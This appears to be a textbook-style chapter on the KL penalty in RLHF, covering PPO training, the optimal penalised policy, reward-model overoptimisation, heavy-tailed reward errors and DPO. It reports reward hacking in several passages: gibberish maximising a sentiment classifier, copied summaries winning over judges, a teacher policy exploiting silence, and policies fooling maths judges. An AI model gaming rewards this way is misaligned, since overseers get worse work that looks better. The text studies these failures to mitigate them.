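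### The penalty inside the reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined this penalty with PPO and a reward model trained on human choices. Their policy was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the notation used here, the objective is

J(π_θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

where the average is over prompts x and responses y from the current policy. The coefficient β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify each nat of distance from the reference. To optimise this with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, Ziegler and colleagues moved the penalty into the reward:

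R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The log-ratio of a single response can be positive or negative, but its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence. It also splits into one term per token, since the probability of a response is a product. The reward at token t becomes

Rₜ = −β ln( π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ), plus r(x, y) if t is the last token

With β = 0.05, the penalty subtracts 0.035 from the reward when the policy samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.4 and the reference gives 0.2. It adds 0.035 when the sampled token is half as likely under the policy as under the reference. The additions cannot outweigh the subtractions on average, because KL divergence is never negative.

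Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to encourage variety and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. The penalty was also part of the task in their style experiments, where they asked judges to reward cheerful or vividly descriptive continuations of a story and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Training without the penalty

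To see what the penalty prevented, Ziegler and colleagues set it to zero and replaced the human judges with a classifier of product reviews that scored how positive a text was. The policy reached an average score of about 8, equivalent to a 99.97% probability of a positive review, but its text was gibberish. Regardless of the story, a typical continuation began with an exclamation mark and then "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

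They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards variety without reference to any other model. The text became more varied but stayed meaningless. This suggests that preserving randomness was not enough, and that the penalty helped by pulling the policy towards natural language.

A programming error also tested the penalty. A change to the code reversed the reward but left the policy regularised towards natural language. The judges had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce it from any starting point. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not restrict its subject matter. The researchers were asleep and did not notice the error until the run had ended.

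### Choosing β, or choosing the distance

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target distance and adjusted β during training:

eₜ = clip( (KLₜ − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ (1 + 0.1 eₜ)

With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 12, the error is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. A measured KL of 50 also raises β by 2%, because the error is clipped at 0.2. At that rate, β takes about 35 adjustments to double. PPO's own adaptive penalty doubles its coefficient in one adjustment, but it controls how far the policy moves in a single update, whereas this controller controls how far the policy moves from the reference over the whole of training.

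The controller's targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text, or 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token over 24-token continuations. With the controller, as with TRPO, the developer picks a distance instead of a penalty coefficient. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

Runs with adaptive control still needed supervision. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control with a starting β between 0.2 and 0.4, but still discarded every run that finished with a KL above 20. In its experiments, larger KL values were associated with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

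### One PPO update with four models

The arrangement became standard with Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and uses four networks:

| Model | Starting point | Changes during PPO? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Supervised model | Yes | Generates the responses |
| Value | Reward model | Yes | Predicts the return from each token onwards |
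| Reward | Supervised model, then trained on comparisons | No | Scores complete responses |
| Reference | Supervised model | No | Supplies probabilities for the penalty |

An update begins with a batch of prompts, 512 for the smaller of the two policies. The policy generates a response to each, and the program stores the probability of every sampled token as π_old for the PPO ratio. The reward model then scores each finished response. The reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the program subtracts β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probabilities from each token's reward.

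Next, the value network turns these rewards into advantages. At each token the program computes how much better things went than predicted,

δₜ = Rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and adds up the present and later surprises with declining weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95. In a summary of 48 tokens, a prediction error at the last token has a weight of only 0.09 in the first token's advantage. Advantages for early tokens therefore depend heavily on the value network's predictions, which is one reason to start that network from the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues also gave the value network its own parameters, because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

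The program updates the policy only at this point, making four passes over the batch with PPO's clipped objective. It also trains the value network to predict the returns. It then discards the batch and uses the updated policy to generate the next one.

The reference penalty enters this loop when the program computes the rewards, before any gradient step, while clipping applies during the gradient steps. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy has already raised it to 0.4. With a clipping range of 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise it above 0.48 on the current batch. If later updates bring the probability to 0.6, that threshold becomes 0.72 for the next batch. The reference penalty, at β = 0.05, has by then grown from 0.035 to 0.055, because it still compares the policy with the reference probability of 0.2.

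Ziegler and colleagues took only four gradient steps on each batch, compared with 320 in the robot experiments, so clipping also had less effect.

The loop kept TRPO's probability ratio and regular supply of fresh samples, but little else. It had no limit on the measured KL divergence of each step, no Fisher matrix to shape the update direction, no line search and no guarantee of improvement. Its objective again included a KL divergence, but this one measured distance from the reference policy instead of the previous policy, with the arguments in the opposite order.

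The reference penalty is a KL divergence with the policy in training as its first argument, so it heavily penalises producing text that the reference would almost never produce, but only fairly lightly penalises giving up text that the reference often produces. It therefore discourages gibberish more strongly than repetitiveness.

### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises it is

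π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging expresses the reward through π*:

r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

Now substitute this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π. The terms in π_ref cancel, and what remains is

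J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only policy that maximises the penalised reward, and training on that reward amounts to reducing the KL divergence from π*.

For example, a prompt might have three possible responses with reference probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the exponential factors in the formula are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.7, 0.544 and 0.739, which sum to Z = 1.983. Dividing by Z gives the second row of the table.

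| β | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.715 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

With β = 1, the response with the lowest reward remains almost as likely as the one with the highest, because the reference policy gave it seven times the probability. Halving β squares the exponential factors, and so does doubling every reward, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues standardised their rewards to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses.

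For real language models, π* is impractical to compute directly because Z sums over every possible continuation. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so there are more than 10¹¹² continuations of 24 tokens. In the review-classifier experiment, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference and weighting them by exp(r/β), which is practical only when π* stays fairly close to the reference. After two million training continuations, the number they used in their main experiments, PPO was still well short of the estimated optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap. The formula therefore gives the policy that training approaches, but developers may stop well before reaching it.

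### Why the unpenalised policy collapses, and the Bayesian reading

The last row of the table shows the objective without a penalty. Average reward weights each response's reward by its probability, so moving probability from a worse response to a better one always raises the average. It is highest when the best response has all the probability, or when responses tied for best share it.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and argue that neither better exploration nor a better reward would fix it. A model trained on a perfect measure of humour would still tell everyone the same joke. They discuss the objection that some tasks, such as translation, need only one best answer. They reply that a full distribution still helps there, because it shows how uncertain the model is and allows better ways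 of choosing an answer than taking the most probable one.

They interpret the penalised optimum π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In the three-response example with β = 1, the prior favours the first response over the third by 7 to 1, and the evidence favours the third over the first by 7.4 to 1, so the two nearly cancel. A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence. In this interpretation, PPO performs variational inference, which means fitting a manageable distribution to a posterior that cannot be computed.

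This view separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. If the only requirement is that a model never swears, the target is the reference distribution with all responses that contain swearing removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Developers can sample from this target without further training by discarding each response that contains a swear word and generating another. A poor result from PPO can come from either a bad target or a bad approximation of a good one.

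Korbak and colleagues question whether reinforcement learning is a suitable framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a KL term leads to degenerate text, while a related method that minimises a different KL divergence, and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, performs about as well as the penalised version. They infer that the KL term accounts for the success. The evidence supports their view of the objective, but that view does not change the gradient steps that PPO takes. They also concede that it offers little help in choosing settings and does not explain why reward in one set of experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

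The formula can also give extreme odds at realistic values of β. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05. At that value, a lead of 1 in reward multiplies a response's odds in π* by e²⁰, or about 485 million, although the reward model predicts that a judge would prefer that response only 73% of the time. A lead of 0.1, which predicts a preference of 52.5%, multiplies the odds by 7.4. The exact posterior at such a β can be close to collapse, so a trained model's variety may come as much from unfinished optimisation as from the penalty.

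### Relatives with a moving reference

Exponential reweighting is older than its use on language models. Relative entropy policy search, a reinforcement-learning method from 2010, limits the KL divergence from the most recent data and weights actions by an exponential of their estimated advantage. Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), from 2018, reweights the previous policy in a similar way and then fits a network to the result. In both methods, the distribution being reweighted changes at every iteration, which makes the KL limit a trust region. Jaques and colleagues had adapted one of their algorithms from a method of this kind, replacing its moving prior with a fixed one.

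The three-response example shows how much the result depends on that choice. Training again with β = 1, using the first optimum for β = 1 as the new reference, gives probabilities of 0.092, 0.193 and 0.715, the same as a single round with β = 0.5. After ten such rounds, all with the same penalty, the third response has 99.99% of the probability and almost nothing remains of the original reference.

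### What human judges preferred

OpenAI ran all three projects that established this recipe, using models far weaker than today's. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, 5,000 human choices were enough to train a model whose continuations judges preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% for descriptive text.

After training on 60,000 labels, the model wrote summaries that judges preferred to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. These scores overstated the summaries' quality, because the model had mostly learned to copy. It reproduced whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Judges had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they could easily check a copied sentence for accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the judges had measured something other than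 the quality the researchers wanted. The reference penalty did little to prevent copying, since GPT-2 already copied some of the time.

The same project also tried to keep the reward model reliable by continuing to collect judgements of the policy's latest responses. PPO generated fresh responses with or without this extra labelling, so the two versions differed only in their labels. Judges preferred summaries from the version with fresh labels 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news. But results varied considerably between training runs, and continuous labelling complicated both the software and quality control. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in large batches instead.

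Stiennon and colleagues followed that advice and supervised their labellers closely. They trained policies of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on Reddit posts, with a public dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Judges preferred the 1.3-billion model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of the advantage came from the policies writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, judges still preferred the 6.7-billion model's summaries about 65% of the time. Training that model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues also found that optimising the policy further against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

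InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to general instructions, with a penalty at each token for departing from the supervised model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that judges preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They also preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size 73% of the time, and this comparison best isolates the effect of the later training stages.

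The reference penalty did not preserve everything. After PPO, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by adding a third term to the objective,

γ E[ ln π_θ(z) ]

where z is a text from the pretraining data and γ is a weight, here unrelated to discounting. This term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, and it left the judges' preferences almost unchanged. One likely reason why the KL penalty had not been enough is that PPO computes it only on responses to the training prompts, so it puts no direct price on changes in how the model handles other kinds of text.

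## Overoptimisation: what the KL penalty prevents and what it does not

Ziegler and colleagues used the reference penalty partly to keep the policy near text that the reward model could score reliably. If this works, a higher score should mean a better response as long as the policy stays near the reference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as protection against reward-model errors.

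### The gold-reward experiments

Tracking true quality through a whole training run would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard, treating its score as the true quality of a response. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as chosen. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score. The design leaves out one source of error, the gap between what human judges choose and what people want.

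They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no reference penalty except in one set of runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which trains nothing: the policy generates n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The picked responses follow a new distribution, whose distance from the original policy is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.4 nats for the best of 10 and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

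In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref), the gain in gold reward over the starting policy closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the initial gain and β the damage that builds up with distance. This β is a fitted coefficient, not the weight of the reference penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when the KL is 4 nats and returns to zero at 16 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve declines more slowly. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds very close to the starting policy.

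The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement-learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then used it to successfully predict the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula by trying several forms and keeping the one that fitted and extrapolated best.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many different comparisons did. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

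PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour greatly. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much two different methods have optimised.

### A penalty that acts like early stopping

In the remaining runs, Gao and colleagues varied the reference penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given distance from the reference, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty, so the penalty did not steer the policy towards real improvements. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference, much as stopping the run early would have. Penalised runs did reach a higher proxy score at each distance, which widened the gap between apparent and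 true quality.

Stopping early is still useful, because ending training before the peak avoids the decline. But the developer has to know roughly where the peak is, and the penalty doesn't help locate it. Gao and colleagues also warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

PPO limits how much the policy changes in each update, and as a side effect this slows its movement away from the reference. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that this side effect appeared to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit reference penalty did, and says the reason is unknown.

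### Why the true score falls

Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. Average true quality therefore rises half as much as the proxy score, but it keeps rising with more optimisation.

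Quality can fall only if the relation between the proxy reward and the true reward changes as the policy moves. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are better throughout the comparison data, so the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then lengthen its answers past the point where that helps. They attribute most of the decline to failures of this kind.

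Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses should therefore help. If each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance and the coefficients stay constant, their formula implies an extra gain of βd ln k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

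### How a small divergence can hide a large error

Because KL divergence averages log-ratios, a policy can make a very rare response thousands of times more likely at little cost, provided that the response remains fairly rare. Take a response that the reference produces once in a million times, and raise its probability to 1%. The divergence is

0.01 ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

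If the policy gives this response 1% of the time and the reward model overrates it by 1,000, the average proxy reward rises by 10. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 subtracts less than 0.01. In the other 99% of cases the policy behaves exactly as before, so its true quality has hardly changed.

Whether a policy can greatly increase its proxy reward with little KL divergence depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The table compares two cases. In both, an overrating of 100 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference, but the probability falls as the inverse square of the error in the first case and exponentially in the second. Each row gives the KL divergence needed to raise the average proxy reward by 10.

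| Size of the error | Probability the policy must give it | KL cost, probability falls as a power | KL cost, probability falls exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 0.60 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 nats | 0.87 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 nats | 0.91 nats |

In the first case, the policy can get the same reward with less and less KL divergence by exploiting more extreme errors. In the second, the KL divergence required levels off at about 0.92 nats.

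*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy meets both. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. When true quality has a light tail, a policy within the KL limit can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the reference. The exact formula for the best penalised policy also fails, because its normalising sum Z becomes infinite.

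For light-tailed rewards, a KL limit also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the limit does. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, for normally distributed rewards, a limit of K nats allows the average to rise by at most √(2K) standard deviations, or 4 standard deviations at 8 nats. The same square root explains why gold reward at first grows roughly in proportion to d in the best-of-n experiments.

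Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality itself has no upper limit.

The theorems show that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded reward rules out catastrophe. They think catastrophe is more likely when developers fix a target KL distance, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their controller, because the policy can then use its whole KL allowance on rare, extreme errors. They support this with an informal model, not a proof.

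### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, with some doubt only about Starling's scores for random tokens.

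Sampling rarely turns up extreme cases, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced the best sequence they found in 1% of its outputs would have a KL divergence of over 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The sequence was so improbable under the chat model that the gain would not justify the divergence. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a better search might find sequences that raise the reward with less divergence.

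Light tails do not make the penalty sufficient, since Gao and colleagues still saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, and one of their examples shows how this can lower quality even when every distribution is light-tailed. In the example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, where it has a normal error with variance 4. Excellent responses are very rare, so selecting for extremely high proxy scores yields mostly middling responses with large positive errors, and average quality returns to where it started.

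### When the reference is only an imitation

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in the KL penalty that doesn't depend on the tails of the reward. Developers trust the people who wrote the training text, but the penalty compares the policy with a model that imitates those people.

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to the human demonstrators. Suppose the demonstrators never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is a good one, since the demonstrators' behaviour diverges from it by only 0.01 nats. A policy that takes the action half the time diverges from the imitator by 1.6 nats, but its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite because they never take that action.

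It is reasonable for an imitator to leave such probabilities above zero, because its data don't determine what the demonstrators would do in an unfamiliar situation. Cohen and colleagues formalised this with an ideal Bayesian imitator that assigns weight to every computable pattern of behaviour, with more weight on patterns that have shorter programs. One pattern is to act like the demonstrators until some new event E occurs and then maximise the reward. If E is simple to describe, the program for this pattern is only slightly longer than the one for the demonstrators alone. Both programs make identical predictions until E occurs, so no amount of data from before E can distinguish them.

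Each extra bit of program length halves the pattern's weight relative to the original. With 20 extra bits, the pattern has about a millionth of the original's weight, so a policy that switches to maximising reward after E adds at most about 14 nats of KL divergence in total, however long it continues. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly.

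Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. They could not find a fixed KL penalty that worked, so they built the policy to stay within a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Each empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Empty turns were also short, which left room for more replies. The first few silences used most of the budget, because after them Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue.

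With a KL budget of 10 nats, the policy moved partway to the same behaviour. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the original model's teaching was preferred to that of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time and to that of the 10-nat policy 85% of the time. Making conversations longer under the same total budget did not make silence less common. A low KL per token therefore offers little protection in a long conversation, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total KL.

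The experiment involved only seven training runs, one of which was discarded because it had learned too little. It shows that a policy can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that few teachers would follow. It does not test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. The ideal imitator in the theorem also cannot be computed.

### Ensembles, other divergences and cautious imitators

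One remedy is to make the reward harder to exploit by scoring each response with an ensemble of reward models, which are likely to disagree about unfamiliar text. The developer can use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), both rules removed the decline in gold reward under best-of-n sampling. Under PPO, they reduced the decline, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. A plain average was less safe, as best-of-n sampling still overoptimised it when 25% of the labels were wrong.

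Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three output layers did about as well as three separate models. Neither kind of ensemble can detect an error that all its members share.

Another remedy replaces KL with a measure that penalises large changes in probability more heavily. The Rényi divergences are a family of such measures, and the one of order 2 is a function of the χ² divergence, which some offline methods also use. Raising the one-in-a-million response to 1% adds 0.08 nats of KL but 4.6 nats of order-2 Rényi divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, it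 also kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than KL did. But they note that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create the heavy tails by altering the rewards or attacking the reward model.

Total variation distance would be a poor replacement for KL divergence. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets the policy give 1% probability to any response, including one that the reference would never produce. Giving such a response any probability would make the KL divergence from the reference infinite. Cohen and colleagues proved that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward gain probability, even if the reference perfectly copies the demonstrators.

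One proposal is to change the reference policy used in the KL penalty. The new reference is a cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the demonstrators assigns to it. If the true model is among these, a policy's KL divergence from the demonstrators is never larger than its divergence from the imitator. The imitator's action probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is used to ask a human for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model.

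### Tests on newer models

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold reward achievable with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain, but the returns to more data clearly diminish.

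Their theory also indicates that the KL divergence a policy can safely reach from the reference grows with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. A hundred times as many comparisons therefore justifies only about 2 to 5 more nats. They tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of the reference's own responses but did not train a policy, so their results support the general pattern but do not retest the reinforcement-learning curve.

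Studies that do train policies still find that the gold score rises and then falls. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the reward, and a language model with 120 billion parameters supplied the gold score. When the judge gave its verdict directly, the gold score eventually collapsed while the training reward rose. When the judge reasoned first, the gold score peaked higher and fell less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fits offline methods that use no separate reward model.

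A KL distance from the reference model that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares training with a KL penalty relative to the reference model and training with an entropy bonus instead, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. With the entropy bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at KL values that the other two reached without immediate collapse. Well-tuned runs with the KL penalty stayed stable and close to the reference model.

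Some exploits involve no unusual text. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), policies trained on school mathematics easily learned to exploit language-model judges that had no special training for the task. The judges accepted ordinary incorrect solutions. The reference penalty probably does little to prevent such exploits, as with the copied summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' work.

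## Direct preference optimisation: training on a fixed set of preferences, 2023

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a reward model and then running PPO. With a reference penalty, PPO training runs four networks and generates new responses for every batch. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a much simpler procedure has the same optimum, and presented it as a way to solve the RLHF problem without reinforcement learning. DPO needs no separate reward model or value network, only the policy and the frozen reference policy. It trains the policy on preference pairs with the kind of loss normally used for reward models, and generates no responses during training.

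### From the reward to the policy and back

RLHF turns comparisons into a reward, and then the reward into a policy. DPO skips the middle step by writing the reward in terms of the policy. The exact formula for π*, the best policy under the penalty, rearranges to

r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

This looks unhelpful at first, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it appears in both rewards and cancels:

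r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β ln( π*(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β ln( π*(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) )

The chance that a judge picks y⁺ is σ of this difference, and every term in it is a probability that a language model can compute. The last step is to put the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π*, and to choose its parameters by maximum likelihood. With the implicit reward

r̂(x, y) = β ln( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

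the DPO loss is

L_DPO = −E[ ln σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) ) ]

This is the reward-model loss with r̂ in place of r. The earlier example with three responses confirms the inversion at β = 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Probability under π* | True reward | Implicit reward of π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.353 | 0 | −0.684 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.274 | 1 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.373 | 2 | 1.316 |

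Every implicit reward is lower than the true one by ln Z = 0.684, so the differences between responses are unchanged. The third response's reward is 2 higher than the first's in both columns, which gives the same predicted probability, 88%, that a judge will prefer the third response to the first.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that the reward can be written in this form without loss of generality. Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Among rewards that are equivalent in this sense, exactly one has the form β ln(π/π_ref), as long as the reference gives every response some probability.

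### The gradient

In one training step, the program adds up the token log-probabilities of both responses under both models. The responses and the reference policy never change, so developers can compute the reference's share once before training starts, which Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, lists as a way to save memory. The gradient of the loss is

∇L_DPO = −β E[ σ( r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺) ) · ( ∇ ln π_θ(y⁺ | x) − ∇ ln π_θ(y⁻ | x) ) ]

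The bracket on the right is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The σ term in front is the same weight as in reward-model training, but computed from the implicit reward. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference and all implicit rewards are zero. It then rises for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly, reaching 0.88 if the rejected response's reward is higher by 2, and falls for the rest. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight could make the model's text degenerate.

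For a given pair, the reference policy affects only the weight of the push, not its direction. Together with β, it determines how soon the push fades. At β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments, a lead of 2 requires a gap of 20 nats between the two log-ratios, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by 485 million. For responses of 200 tokens, though, this only requires raising the chosen response's log-probability by 0.05 nats per token and lowering the rejected one's by the same amount.

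### What the equivalence assumes

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss by assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but those of real judges may not. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF still share an optimum when this assumption is wrong, if the best-fitting rewards are finite. That condition fails easily when data are scarce. A pair with only one judgement looks unanimous, so the best fit puts the two rewards infinitely far apart.

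The data must also cover the responses that the policy might produce. Suppose that judges in the three-response example compare only the first and third responses. At β = 1, the loss is at its minimum whenever the third is 1.056 times as likely as the first, regardless of the second's probability. The optimum (0.353, 0.274, 0.373) satisfies this, but so does (0.035, 0.927, 0.037), which puts 93% of the probability on a response that no judge saw. The two policies have the same DPO loss, although their KL divergences from the reference are 0.34 and 1.28 nats respectively. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example with infinitely many solutions. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that DPO controls the ratio of the chosen to the rejected probability, but does not keep either probability close to its reference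 value.

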